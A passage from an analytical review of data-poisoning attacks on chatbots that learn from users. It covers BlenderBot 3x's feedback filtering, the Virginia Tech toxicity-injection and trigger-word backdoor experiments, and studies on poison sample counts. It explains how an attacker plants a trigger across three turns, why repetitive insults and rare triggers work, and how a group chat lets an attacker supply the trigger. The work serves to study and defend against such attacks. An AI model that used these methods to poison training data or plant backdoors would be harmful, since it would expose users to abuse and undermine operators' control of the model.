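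The researchers therefore trained BlenderBot 3x mainly to imitate its own good replies and avoid its bad ones, which a second model, the reward model, told apart. They used the standard training loss for the good replies and Cringe loss for the bad ones. Cringe loss lowers the probability of each token in a bad reply relative to another token that the model might plausibly have written there.

This design makes an attack harder because the user's message is now only part of the context *c*, and the chatbot writes the response *r*. An attacker has to get the chatbot to write something abusive and then get the system to accept it as good. *LLM Hypnosis* describes a way to do this when users' ratings go into training. In BlenderBot 3x, the reward model stood between users' ratings and the chatbot's training, although the reward model's own training data included users' ratings.

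To keep dishonest ratings out of the reward model, Xu and colleagues removed users who disagreed too often with its predictions, as Ju and colleagues had proposed. Trained on the 94,428 raw user ratings, the model judged replies correctly 80.7% of the time. Removing suspicious users raised this to 82.0%. About 23,000 judgements from paid workers helped much more. A model trained on them alone reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised this to 89.2%.

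For the full-size model, the researchers also discarded replies labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had produced unsafe messages. They then compared the new version with the old one:

- In safe contexts from 213 conversations, paid workers judged 0.4% of the new version's replies inappropriate, down from 1.3%. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%.
- On the public website, users flagged 0.07% of replies as inappropriate, down from 0.15%. This comparison covered 957 conversations, so at the usual length it probably rests on only about a dozen flags.

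Both versions used the same improved safety classifier on the website, so the classifier cannot explain the difference between them there. The results suggest that a chatbot can learn from a partly hostile public and become safer. They don't show how much of the improvement came from judging users, because Xu and colleagues don't report results for a full-size version trained without that rule.

Learning from good and bad replies did not make the chatbot safer with hostile users. In the most adversarial conversations, the smaller model's share of safe replies fell from 64% to 60%. The researchers then added examples in which the chatbot changed the subject after an unsafe message. They also trained it not to do this in harmless conversations, because otherwise it avoided ordinary topics too. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%. However, the same classifier had picked out the unsafe training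 examples and scored the replies, so the test could miss abuse that the classifier did not recognise.

### How attackers can earn or avoid a reputation

User-level trust works against people who misbehave often under one name, but an attacker can build a good reputation first and exploit it later. In the earlier example, an abusive message with an *f* of 0.2 would fail if judged alone, but from a user whose other messages average 0.9, it scores 0.55 and stays in the training data. The soft score thus protects an attacker who poisons only occasionally in the same way it protects an honest person who makes an occasional mistake. SafetyMix did not test this, because its trolls followed a fixed pattern regardless of the filter.

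An attacker can also use many accounts. If each sends only one or two toxic messages, a user-level method has few messages per user to average, and banning an account barely hinders the attacker. Vote rigging poses a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that looking for abnormal voters exposed some forms of cheating, but warned that multiple accounts weaken this defence. Even with a filter on the votes themselves, the best attacks raised a model by more than six places. Operators can make new accounts harder to obtain, for example with the bot detection that *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) treats as a basic safeguard. These studies concern votes, so they provide little evidence of how many accounts an attacker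 would need to make a chatbot toxic.

An attacker's contribution also doesn't always look hostile. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praises a chatbot for harmful replies it should have refused to give. The praise is polite, so a filter that checks each user message in isolation could let it through. Judging the user would help only if the system also considered which replies the user was praising.

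But a strict rule excludes honest people. Someone who swears about a bad day or quotes a colleague's insult may trigger the safety classifier and lose their influence on the chatbot. In BlenderBot 3's adversarial conversations, paid workers still agreed with 81% of the users' thumbs-up ratings, compared with 92% in standard ones. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that people who are rude to a chatbot often rate it sincerely. Disagreement is also weak evidence of bad faith. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that people can legitimately prefer different replies, so there is often no correct rating to compare theirs with. A system that trusts only typical users could end up ignoring a group that speaks or judges differently from the majority.

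### After BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues released about 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback, after removing identifying details. Their June 2023 report appears to be Meta's last detailed account of the system. Meta had planned repeated rounds of deployment and retraining, but the published results cover only one round with the public's data. The BlenderBot 3x results therefore don't show whether errors would build up or correct themselves over many rounds, a question Ju and colleagues had left open.

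Later researchers have adopted parts of the idea. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is from their choices between pairs of replies, so that a system can distinguish careful judgements from careless ones. An attacker may also be very attentive, so this does not yet test honesty. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on users' long-term conversation histories and reports better results for individual users, but leaves safer reward models to future work.

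Two papers from 2026 show that the problem is still open. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a language model judges whether each piece of feedback would be useful to users in general. The annotation guidelines base this judgment on the comment and its conversation, not on the person's record. *Utility Under Attack* studies false entries in the stored memory of AI agents and uses labels that record how far to trust each source. It assumes that these labels are correct and does not test an attacker who gains a higher level of trust.

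## The Virginia Tech experiment: raising toxicity across all queries

In 2023 computer scientists at Virginia Tech poisoned a chatbot's conversations in the laboratory, retrained it on them and counted its toxic replies, a test that outsiders could not run on Tay. The project had a $600,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation. One of its opening questions was whether a chatbot becomes 5% toxic if 5% of a dataset is toxic (Virginia Tech, 2023).

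Weeks and colleagues found that after an attack on 5% of the training conversations, their two chatbots gave toxic replies to 0.6% and 1.1% of clean queries, but to 21% and 17% of toxic ones. They presented the work as the first systematic study of toxicity injection through dialogue-based learning. Si (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, had already measured how toxic public chatbots were without such an attack.

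### Two chatbots and their simulated users

One of the two chatbots, DD-BART, represented what a hobbyist or a small company might build. The researchers took BART, a general language model with 140 million weights, and fine-tuned it on DailyDialog, a collection of 13,118 conversations from websites for learners of English. The other was a version of BlenderBot with 400 million weights, a much smaller ancestor of BlenderBot 3. Facebook had fine-tuned this version on dialogues that show personality, knowledge and empathy.

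Both models were small even by 2023 standards. ChatGPT and GPT-3 were not available for this kind of fine-tuning, and the researchers lacked the computing power to retrain a larger BlenderBot.

Hiring people for tens of thousands of conversations would have been expensive and raised ethical concerns, so other chatbots played the users. A BlenderBot with about a billion weights talked to DD-BART, and a second copy of the 400-million-weight BlenderBot talked to the first. Each conversation began with a sentence from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between paid workers who play assigned characters, and ran for ten turns. The researchers generated 24,000 conversations for each chatbot. The rest of the experiment went as follows:

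1. In a chosen share of the conversations, from 1% to 40%, an automated attacker wrote toxic messages in the user's place.
2. The researchers cut the conversations into 120,000 pairs for each chatbot. The response was always a message from the user's side, and the context was the three turns before it.
3. They drew 60,000 of these pairs at random and fine-tuned the chatbot on them. They did this five times with different draws.
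4. They gave each retrained chatbot 1,000 clean contexts from PersonaChat and 1,000 toxic contexts from Reddit, and a toxicity classifier counted the toxic replies.

Each published rate is an average over the five trials, covering 5,000 replies in total. The Reddit contexts all came from threads in which a toxic message had drawn a toxic reply, because the researchers wanted to make toxic responses from the chatbot as likely as possible. The rates for toxic queries are therefore closer to a worst case than to the rate an ordinary rude user would see.

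Retraining without an attack did little harm to the chatbots. On an automatic coherence score from 0 to 1, DD-BART rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and BlenderBot fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

### Why the toxic turn follows a harmless one

Both chatbots started with a strong tendency to answer politely. To overcome it, the attacker needed training pairs with a harmless context and an abusive response. The attacker's first insult created such a pair because it directly followed one of the chatbot's polite messages.

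Weeks and colleagues poisoned every turn the attacker could write in the conversations they selected. If that means all five of the user's turns, only the first insult has a completely clean context. The three turns of context before each later insult include an earlier one, so four of the five pairs train the chatbot to answer abuse with abuse.

The training data also contains many clean contexts with civil replies, which contradict the link between a clean context and a toxic reply. On the same assumption, when the attacker poisons 1% of conversations, only about one clean context in 500 has an insult as its response. Toxic contexts, however, occur almost only in the poisoned conversations, where the response is nearly always another insult. The chatbot may have answered the attacker politely, for example with an apology, but dialogue-based learning discards the chatbot's own messages,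 which would have been the only examples of someone staying civil under abuse.

A later experiment by the same group fits this explanation. Cheruvu and colleagues built a training set in which 30% of the pairs were toxic. They took the toxic pairs from existing collections, including Reddit threads and conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot, and the clean pairs from PersonaChat. The retrained chatbots gave almost no toxic replies to clean queries, although one based on BART gave toxic replies to 22.8% of toxic queries. In this dataset small talk always had a polite response, whereas the attacker in the earlier experiment had interrupted the small talk. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as the classifiers used to judge the replies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

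### How often the chatbots turned toxic

The table gives the response toxicity rate when the toxic messages came from a chatbot that the researchers had trained to be abusive. This source was the most effective against clean queries.

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, clean queries | BlenderBot, clean queries | DD-BART, toxic queries | BlenderBot, toxic queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.64% | 0.58% |
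| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 9.58% | 4.64% |
| 5% | 0.58% | 1.14% | 20.74% | 17.24% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 2.66% | 37.80% | 24.38% |
| 20% | 12.22% | 5.60% | 52.90% | 34.18% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 7.60% | 60.52% | 40.06% |
| 40% | 35.40% | 8.70% | 66.54% | 42.88% |

For toxic queries, the rate of toxic responses jumps as soon as any conversations are poisoned, then rises more slowly. For clean queries, it stays close to zero until the attacker has poisoned between 5% and 10% of the conversations. As the poisoned share grows from 10% to 40%, DD-BART's rate on clean queries rises tenfold, while BlenderBot's roughly triples and nearly levels off.

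If the attacker wrote all five user turns in each poisoned conversation, about 2% of the clean contexts in the training data would have a toxic response at an injection rate of 10%, 8% at 30% and 12% at 40%. A chatbot that simply reproduced these proportions would give toxic responses to clean queries at the same rates. BlenderBot stayed near these figures, but DD-BART far exceeded them at the higher injection rates. Training on many pairs with toxic contexts may have made DD-BART more likely to give toxic responses in general, including to clean queries, but the researchers did not test this.

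Cheruvu and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that poisoning 1% of a training set is enough to make a chatbot toxic. This is fair for toxic queries, where DD-BART's rate of toxic replies rose from 0.64% without an attack to 13.78% with the source that worked best at 1%. But the claim barely holds for clean queries. The highest rates at 1% were 0.12% for DD-BART, or six toxic replies out of 5,000 compared with none without an attack, and 0.20% for BlenderBot, or ten compared with two. At 0.12%, a service that answered a million clean queries a day would still send about 1,200 toxic replies, but an attacker who wants ordinary users to notice a change would need to poison far more than 1% of the training set.

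If the classifier missed toxic replies as often as it misses toxic Wikipedia comments, DD-BART's true rate would be about 32%, rather than the measured 21.98%. However, when Weeks and colleagues used the same classifier to screen the poisoned conversations, it caught about 96% of the toxic messages. If the retrained chatbots used insults similar to the attacker's, the measured rate is nearly accurate.

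In the one partial replication, Cheruvu and colleagues used the original code and data to repeat an attack on DD-BART that disguised the toxic messages to get past filters. With no filter, the rate for toxic queries was 54.8%, close to the original 56.8%, while the rate for clean queries was 13.8%, compared with 18.7%. In the undisguised attack, the original five trials had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point at 30%. The rate for clean queries therefore seems to vary more between experiments than between trials of the same experiment, so its exact value is less reliable than the general shape of the curve.

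### From single replies to whole conversations

A rate per reply can make the effect on users look smaller than it is, because people exchange many messages with a chatbot. If each reply is toxic with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic reply in a conversation of *n* replies is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For ten replies to clean queries, this gives:

- about 92% for DD-BART after an attack on 30% of conversations (*p* = 21.98%)
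- about 55% for BlenderBot after the same attack (*p* = 7.60%)
- about 1% for DD-BART after an attack on 1% of conversations (*p* = 0.12%).

So at the high injection rate, nearly everyone who talks to DD-BART for a few minutes would meet some abuse.

Real replies are not independent, for two reasons. First, a conversation tends to stay on one topic, and some topics or ways of writing probably draw more abuse than others. Toxic replies would then concentrate in certain conversations, so a smaller share of people would receive any abuse than the formula predicts. These people would not be a random selection, because those who happen to write in a way that triggers abuse would receive it repeatedly.

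The second reason is that a toxic reply becomes part of the context for the next one. A chatbot that has learned to answer abuse with abuse can then react to its own insult, even if the user stays polite. This doesn't change the chance of a first toxic reply, but it makes later ones more likely. With independent replies, DD-BART would send an average of 2.2 toxic replies in a conversation of ten. If each toxic reply raised the probability for the next one to the 60.52% measured on toxic queries, the average would be about 3.4. This is a rough estimate, since the test used provocative Reddit threads, and a chatbot's own insult during small talk may have a weaker effect. A user who answers the insult angrily would strengthen the effect.

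### Where the toxic messages came from

Weeks and colleagues compared three sources of toxic messages. The simplest was a dataset of abusive tweets, from which the attacker drew at random without regard to the conversation. Another was the abusive chatbot behind the rates in the table above, which they had fine-tuned on toxic online comments and which wrote a reply to the conversation in progress. The third was a general language model that they did not train at all but prompted to write a rude reply to the chatbot's last message. With 30% of conversations poisoned, the response toxicity rates were:

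| Source of toxic messages | DD-BART, clean queries | BlenderBot, clean queries | DD-BART, toxic queries | BlenderBot, toxic queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 1.52% | 0.56% | 38.16% | 36.94% |
| Abusive chatbot | 21.98% | 7.60% | 60.52% | 40.06% |
| Prompted model | 1.96% | 1.92% | 31.34% | 43.22% |

The researchers think the generated messages usually worked better because they fit the conversation. This should help because fine-tuning makes a response more probable given its context, which is easier when the context helps to predict the response. Suppose the chatbot says it has taken up the violin. An insult about its violin playing shares a subject with the context, and many such pairs teach the model to mock whatever the other person has just mentioned. A random tweet that insults a football referee has no connection with violins. The model can learn that such tweets sometimes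 occur, but it can't predict from the context when they will occur or how they will be worded.

But a good fit cannot be the whole explanation, because the prompted model also wrote replies to the chatbot's last message, and against DD-BART it was hardly more effective on clean queries than random tweets were. The tweets were the most effective when queries were toxic and the injection rate was low. At a 5% injection rate, DD-BART's toxicity rate on these queries was 24% with tweets, 21% with the abusive chatbot and 14% with the prompted model.

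The abusive chatbot and DD-BART were both fine-tuned versions of BART. A model may learn to imitate text more easily when it comes from a closely related model, which would explain why the abusive chatbot worked so much better against DD-BART than the prompted model did. But the abusive chatbot was also the best source against BlenderBot on clean queries, so its relation to DD-BART cannot account for all of its success.

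The researchers' measure of toxicity may also have favoured the abusive chatbot over the tweets. They used their own classifier to select the comments the abusive chatbot learned from, to pick out its most toxic replies, and to judge the retrained chatbots. The classifier would easily detect abuse from a chatbot that had learned this style. It might more often miss abuse from one that had learned to insult people the way the tweets did, although it seems to have recognised much of that abuse too, given the high rates for tweets on toxic queries.

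The abusive chatbot took more work than the researchers had expected. Although they had trained it only on toxic exchanges, it gave toxic replies to just 40% of clean queries, so they had to select among its replies. DD-BART came close to this rate, at 35.4%, after an attack on 40% of its conversations. The researchers found the prompted model surprisingly easy to set up, but attacks using it never raised either chatbot's rate of toxic replies to clean queries above 3%, even at the highest injection rate.

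### Why BlenderBot was harder to corrupt

Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted the attack because its makers had fine-tuned it on empathetic and engaging dialogue, though in their conference slides they say only that this "might be" the cause. BlenderBot's makers had claimed in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) that this kind of fine-tuning can reduce the toxicity a model has picked up from large collections of text. But fine-tuning that reduces existing toxicity may not help a chatbot resist new toxicity.

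BlenderBot's resistance is also narrower than the headline figures suggest. At injection rates of 1% and 5%, it gave slightly more toxic replies to clean queries than DD-BART did, and at 10% the difference between them was about as large as the variation between trials. BlenderBot was clearly less toxic only from 20% upwards, and only against two of the three sources. When the prompted model wrote the toxic messages, the two chatbots were equally toxic on clean queries, and BlenderBot was more toxic on toxic queries at every rate from 5% to 40%. If training on empathetic dialogue protected chatbots in general, it should have helped there too.

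BlenderBot differed from DD-BART in several other ways, and any of them could have contributed:

- **Size and earlier training.** BlenderBot had almost three times as many weights. It had also learned from a vast number of real conversations before its fine-tuning. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) gives a figure of 1.5 billion Reddit examples for a larger version. DD-BART had seen only the 13,118 dialogues of its fine-tuning set on top of BART's general training.
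- **Familiar test queries.** *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models* (2021) lists ConvAI2, a dataset derived from PersonaChat, among the clean conversations on which BlenderBot's makers fine-tuned it. The clean test queries also came from PersonaChat, so BlenderBot had already practised polite replies to very similar messages.
- **Changes of subject.** The same paper reports that BlenderBot often drifts away from the topic and asks simple questions, such as whether the user has a pet. A chatbot with this habit has a harmless reply ready for almost any message.
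- **The simulated users.** BlenderBot talked to a copy of itself, so the clean part of its training data consisted of sentences that it might have written anyway. Training on them probably strengthened its existing habits. DD-BART had to learn the style of a different chatbot, which may have left it more open to change.
- **The retraining itself.** The researchers used different training settings for the two models, so that DD-BART's weights changed in about sixteen times as many, though smaller, steps.

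A direct test would fine-tune one copy of BART on empathetic dialogue and another on the same amount of neutral dialogue, then poison both in the same way. If the empathetic copy produced fewer toxic responses, that would support the researchers' explanation. They recommend further study of such datasets but did not run this comparison.

The later experiment by Cheruvu and colleagues removes some of the differences. They fine-tuned BART and BlenderBot on the same data, without simulated users or an abusive chatbot related to either model. When 30% of the pairs contained openly offensive responses, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 14.2% of toxic queries and BART to 22.8%. Some of BlenderBot's resistance therefore seems to be real, although BART also went through the training data more than twice as often. Both models did badly when the poisoned responses were harmful only in context, such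 as agreeing with a toxic remark or ignoring a sign of distress. With 10% of the pairs poisoned this way, BlenderBot's rate was 69.9% and BART's was 79.8%.

BlenderBot had weaknesses of this kind even without an attack. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) tested it alongside other popular chatbots and found safety problems in all of them, especially with replies whose harm depends on the context. A developer who chose BlenderBot because it resisted insults would still need to test it for subtler failures. One version of the backdoor attack also made it abusive almost every time the trigger appeared.

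### What would change in a live service

The simulated users were more polite than the public that talked to BlenderBot 3, and in a live service an attacker's messages would add to hostility from ordinary users. But real users are also more varied than a chatbot, and some answer rudeness with patience. Their replies would give the model examples of civil responses to abuse, which the laboratory data lacked.

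The attack's effect also depends on the makeup of the training data. Weeks and colleagues fine-tuned their chatbots only on new conversations, whereas the self-feeding chatbot of 2019 retrained on both old and new examples. If an operator mixes the new conversations with an equal amount of clean older data, an injection rate of 30% falls to 15%. Judging by the measured curve, DD-BART might then give toxic replies to roughly 8% of clean queries instead of 22%. The researchers also skipped the step that discards low-quality messages before training. In separate tests, toxicity filters removed most of the effect unless the attacker disguised the messages.

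The attack takes a lot of work at rates high enough for ordinary users to notice it. To poison 30% of 24,000 conversations, the attacker has to take part in 7,200 of them and be abusive throughout. Software can produce that many messages, but the experiment did not model the accounts that would have to send them.

All the results come from a single cycle of retraining. In a second cycle, users would be talking to a chatbot that already insults some of them. Those who insulted it back would supply new toxic responses, and toxicity could then grow without further work by the attacker. But offended users might leave, or the operator might notice the complaints and go back to an older version. The outcome would depend largely on how real users react to the chatbot's first insults, which cannot be learned from simulated users.

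## The Virginia Tech experiment: toxicity set off by a chosen word

Weeks and colleagues also tried to make the same two chatbots abusive only when a query contained a particular word, the trigger. After an attack on 10% of conversations, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.82% of queries with the trigger and 1.30% of queries without it. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 6.48% of queries with the trigger, but that figure rose to 70.58% when the attacker used more repetitive insults.

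### Planting a trigger from one side of the conversation

An attacker who could edit the training data would write a message containing the trigger and put an insult straight after it. In a live conversation the chatbot speaks after each of the user's messages, so the attacker cannot place the two side by side. The attack therefore takes three turns:

1. The attacker sends a harmless message with the trigger somewhere in it.
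2. The chatbot answers, usually politely.
3. The attacker replies with an insult.

In the training data, the attacker's insult becomes the response, and the message with the trigger is part of its context. Suppose the trigger is "teapot" (an invented example). The attacker mentions a teapot, the chatbot asks what colour it is, and the attacker replies with an insult. In other conversations, the attacker works the word into messages about trains or the weather before insulting the chatbot. Only the word "teapot" recurs across these conversations, so it becomes the best predictor of abuse.

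The triggers were single words that rarely come up in small talk, so few clean conversations contained a trigger followed by a polite response. More such examples would have weakened the association between the trigger and toxic responses. The attacker also sent fewer insults per conversation than in the indiscriminate attack, because some of its turns went to harmless messages.

The attack works only if the chatbot generalises a little. In the training pairs, the chatbot's own answer always comes between the trigger and the insult. But when a real user says the trigger, the chatbot speaks next, so the insult has to come directly after the trigger.

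The attack may also have the side effect of teaching the chatbot to use the trigger itself. Dialogue-based learning trains the chatbot to imitate users' turns, including the harmless message that contains the trigger. If the chatbot then used the trigger, the word would be in the context of its next reply. Weeks and colleagues tested single replies, so their results do not show whether a chatbot can trigger its own toxic replies this way.

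### Results by injection rate

The researchers tested each retrained chatbot on clean queries, with and without the trigger inserted. Each cell of the table gives the response toxicity rate with the trigger, then the rate without it. The "varied" insults came from the abusive chatbot whose insults had been most effective against clean queries in the indiscriminate attack. The "repetitive" ones came from a version of that chatbot that reused phrases more often.

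| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, varied | BlenderBot, varied | DD-BART, repetitive | BlenderBot, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% / 0.08% | 0.34% / 0% | 0.38% / 0.02% | 7.44% / 0.08% |
| 5% | 48.80% / 0.52% | 8.06% / 0.18% | 68.34% / 0.04% | 28.40% / 0.38% |
| 10% | 74.82% / 1.30% | 6.48% / 0.34% | 81.56% / 0.16% | 70.58% / 0.56% |
| 20% | 86.04% / 2.36% | 2.50% / 0.32% | 97.20% / 0.22% | 97.20% / 0.48% |
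| 30% | 89.62% / 3.28% | 2.18% / 0.36% | 97.02% / 0.30% | 99.50% / 0.58% |
| 40% | 88.84% / 4.84% | 2.36% / 0.56% | 98.10% / 0.48% | 99.88% / 0.56% |

With varied insults, the trigger had no measurable effect on DD-BART at 1%, but at 5% it set off abuse about half the time. Above 20% the attacker gained little, because the rate of abuse with the trigger levelled off near 89%. The rate without the trigger doubled between 20% and 40%, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

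With varied insults, BlenderBot's rate of toxic replies to the trigger peaked at 8.06% and then fell to about 2% as the amount of poison increased. Weeks and colleagues do not explain this odd decline. At 10% poison, the trigger still made a toxic reply about 19 times as likely.

The attack did little damage to ordinary conversation, so an operator who checked only whether the new version still made sense would have found little wrong with it. On a coherence scale from 0 to 1, DD-BART scored 0.83 both without an attack and after an attack on 10% of conversations. BlenderBot fell from 0.80 to 0.76 with repetitive insults, but scored 0.79 when the attacker had poisoned 30%. Its average was lower at 1% and 20%, where the five trials differed widely. A second score, for grammar and structure, changed by less than two points in a hundred.

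### Repetition helps the attack and exposes it

The training formula suggests why repetitive insults worked better. If hundreds of insults share an opening, each pair raises the probability of the same few tokens after the trigger. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a chatbot that has produced the shared opening will tend to finish the insult. Varied insults share much less wording, so the chatbot has to learn a more general association between the trigger and abuse.

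Insults that fitted the conversation had usually worked best in the indiscriminate attack, but in a backdoor attack the chatbot has to learn to associate the insult with the trigger. Because the trigger is unrelated to the subject of the conversation, a stock insult works better than a remark about someone's violin playing.

Repetition may not be the only cause, because the researchers trained the second abusive chatbot on a smaller set of toxic comments, which could also have made its insults cruder or simpler. A cleaner test would compare the effect of planting a set of insults word for word with that of planting a paraphrased version of the same set.

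Weeks and colleagues again credit BlenderBot's empathetic training for its resistance to the varied insults. Whatever the cause, BlenderBot still learned a predictable insult.

Repetition makes the attack easier to detect, because an operator can search the training data for phrases that recur across conversations. A single insult used every time would be trivial to find. The researchers compared random pairs of insults and confirmed that the repetitive source produced longer shared strings of text, but they did not run a filter that removes duplicates, so it is unknown how much an attacker could repeat without being caught. Honest users also repeat themselves ("haha", "that sounds fun"), so a filter that removed every common phrase would also remove a lot of ordinary conversation.

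The trigger has to recur for the attack to work, even if the attacker varies the insults. A word that people almost never use in small talk would suddenly appear in hundreds or thousands of conversations, and an operator who compared word counts between rounds of training might notice it.

Repetition, however, makes the attack harder to detect from the chatbot's replies. After the varied attack on 10% of conversations, an operator who tested DD-BART on 1,000 ordinary queries would expect 13 toxic replies. After the repetitive attack, the operator would expect 1.6, and about one such test in five would produce none.

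### Why text classifiers are easier to attack

Weeks and colleagues concluded that backdoors are harder to plant in a chatbot than in a text classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. They compared their results with those of Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), who in *T-Miner* planted backdoors in 240 classifiers to test a detector. To attack a classifier of restaurant reviews, for example, they added the trigger to hostile reviews and labelled these as favourable. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the trigger produced the wrong label between 97.8% and 99.8% of the time. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) reported a success rate of about 95% with only 1% poisoned, although its trigger was a whole sentence.

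Some of this gap arises because poisoned examples are counted differently. Every poisoned example for a classifier links the trigger to the wrong label, but only some of the pairs from a poisoned conversation link it to an insult. This difference cannot account for the results at 1%, where the most successful attack on a chatbot reached only 7.44%. Toxic replies that the toxicity classifier missed cannot explain much of the gap either, because it flagged up to 99.88% of the replies in the strongest attacks, so it could evidently detect this kind of abuse.

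The attacker's limited access is a more likely reason. Azizi and colleagues could edit both the text and its label, but the attacker in a conversation has to work around the chatbot's replies.

Dialogue generation is also harder to corrupt than classification. A classifier chooses from a few labels, and the attacker needs to change only that choice. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* that a single message in dialogue can have many suitable replies with different meanings. The trigger has to make all the polite ones less likely. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *AdvBDGen* that, when they poisoned little of the data, an informal writing style was a less reliable trigger in text generation than in classification.

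Sun and colleagues had already planted a backdoor in a dialogue model and reported a high success rate. They trained the model on film subtitles and paired messages containing a trigger with racist or sexist replies. However, they wrote both sides of each poisoned pair and poisoned half of the data. A dialogue model can evidently learn such an association when the attacker has enough control, which suggests that the Virginia Tech attack was difficult partly because the attacker worked from only one side of the conversation.

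*Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that conversation makes models more vulnerable, because an attacker can spread a trigger over several turns so that the backdoor activates only when every part has appeared. Both conclusions can be true, since a conversation allows more kinds of trigger than a single message, but an attacker who writes only one side of it may need more poisoned examples to teach the model any of them.

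### Does the share of poisoned data matter, or the number?

These percentages may make a large service seem safer than it is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing chat model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

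Weeks and colleagues used 60,000 pairs in every training run, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with the percentage, and their results don't show which of the two matters. If only the number matters, an attacker would not need ten times as many poisoned conversations for a service ten times as large.

This is more plausible for a backdoor than for an indiscriminate attack. Extra clean conversations do little to weaken the link between a rare trigger and toxic responses, because they contain almost no polite responses to that trigger. They do contain many polite responses to ordinary small talk, which can counteract an indiscriminate attack. The finding may not carry over fully to dialogue-based learning, because Souly and colleagues wrote whole training examples and did not try to teach insults.

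### How often ordinary users would meet the trigger

A backdoor that works three times in four sounds far more harmful than one that misfires on 1.30% of other queries. For ordinary users the misfires can matter more, because most queries do not contain the trigger. If *k* out of 1,000 queries contain it, the expected number of toxic replies from DD-BART after an attack on 10% of conversations is:

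$$0.7482\,k + 0.0130\,(1000 - k)$$

The first term counts replies to people who used the trigger and the second counts replies to everyone else.

| Queries with the trigger, per 1,000 | Toxic replies to these queries | Toxic replies to other queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 13 |
| 17 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 37 | 12 |

When one query in 1,000 contains the trigger, about 95% of the toxic replies go to people who didn't use it. When 50 in 1,000 do, that share falls to a quarter. The poisoning causes these replies too, since DD-BART gave none without an attack.

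*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts how often words appear in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. "Penguin" appears in about 0.9 of every 1,000 rounds of conversation and "explain" in about 53. "Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, appears in one round in 24,000. These counts may include the chatbot's answers, in which case users type the words less often. With a trigger as rare as "petrichor", a chatbot answering a million queries would give about 31 toxic replies to people who used the word and 13,000 to people who did not.

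A backdoor with a rare trigger therefore affects ordinary users like an indiscriminate attack, but more weakly. At the same injection rate, the indiscriminate attack made DD-BART give toxic responses to 34 in 1,000 clean queries. Choosing a rare word doesn't help an attacker who wants to hurt as many people as possible.

A common word reaches more people but is probably harder to turn into a trigger, so the 37 toxic replies in the table are likely an overestimate. With 10% of conversations poisoned, about 54,000 of the 60,000 training pairs come from clean conversations. A word that appears in 5% of messages would be in the three-turn context of roughly 7,700 of these clean pairs, all with civil responses. The attack adds a few thousand toxic pairs at most, so in the training data the word would be followed by civil responses more often than toxic ones. A word that appears in 0.1% of messages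 would be in the context of only about 160 clean pairs.

*BadNL* (2020), a study of backdoors in language models, describes a similar conflict. It recommends triggers that overlap little with clean data, so that the model keeps working normally, but advises against rare words because human readers notice them. Weeks and colleagues tested only uncommon words, so their success rates do not show what would happen with an everyday word.

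Larger, newer models also misfire. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) planted backdoors in models with 7 to 20 billion weights to make them leak private information. Single-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries, close to DD-BART's 1.30%. Requiring two words together cut this to 0.3% or less. A two-word trigger is a poor choice for an attacker who relies on users to say it, since people will use both words together less often than either one alone.

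### When the attacker can say the trigger

The attacker cannot insert the trigger word into someone else's private chat, so the backdoor harms only people who happen to use the word themselves. If the trigger is a rare word, almost nobody will use it.

In a group conversation, the attacker can supply the trigger. Suppose a chatbot answers questions in a gardening forum and reads the last three messages before it replies. The attacker posts a harmless remark that contains the trigger, and the next person asks when to prune roses. The trigger is still in the context, so the chatbot's answer may be abusive. The attacker can choose the moment and the victim, and can post another remark if the first one fails. If each attempt independently had a 74.82% chance of success, two attempts would produce at least one toxic reply about 94% of the time.

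A rare trigger helps the attacker here because developers are unlikely to type it while testing, and other forum members will not set off the backdoor by accident and alert the operator before the attacker is ready. Someone who reads the thread afterwards would see a harmless remark, an ordinary question and an abusive reply from the chatbot, and would have little reason to suspect the person who made the remark.

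Weeks and colleagues describe this use of a backdoor but did not test it in a group. A busy thread might weaken the attack, because a few new messages would push the trigger out of a three-turn context. A chatbot with a longer context would retain the trigger longer but also read more unrelated text, and the experiment does not show how reliably the trigger would then produce toxic replies.

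## Sensitive topics as triggers

A backdoor triggered by a popular subject, such as a politician or abortion, would reach far more ordinary users than one triggered by a rare word. Researchers have trained language models to change their answers when a particular name or subject comes up, in one case with only 26 poisoned examples. Those answers became slanted or wrong rather than abusive, and the attackers had more access than an ordinary user. Some older chatbots were more toxic on certain subjects even without an attack.

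### What unaltered chatbots did in 2022

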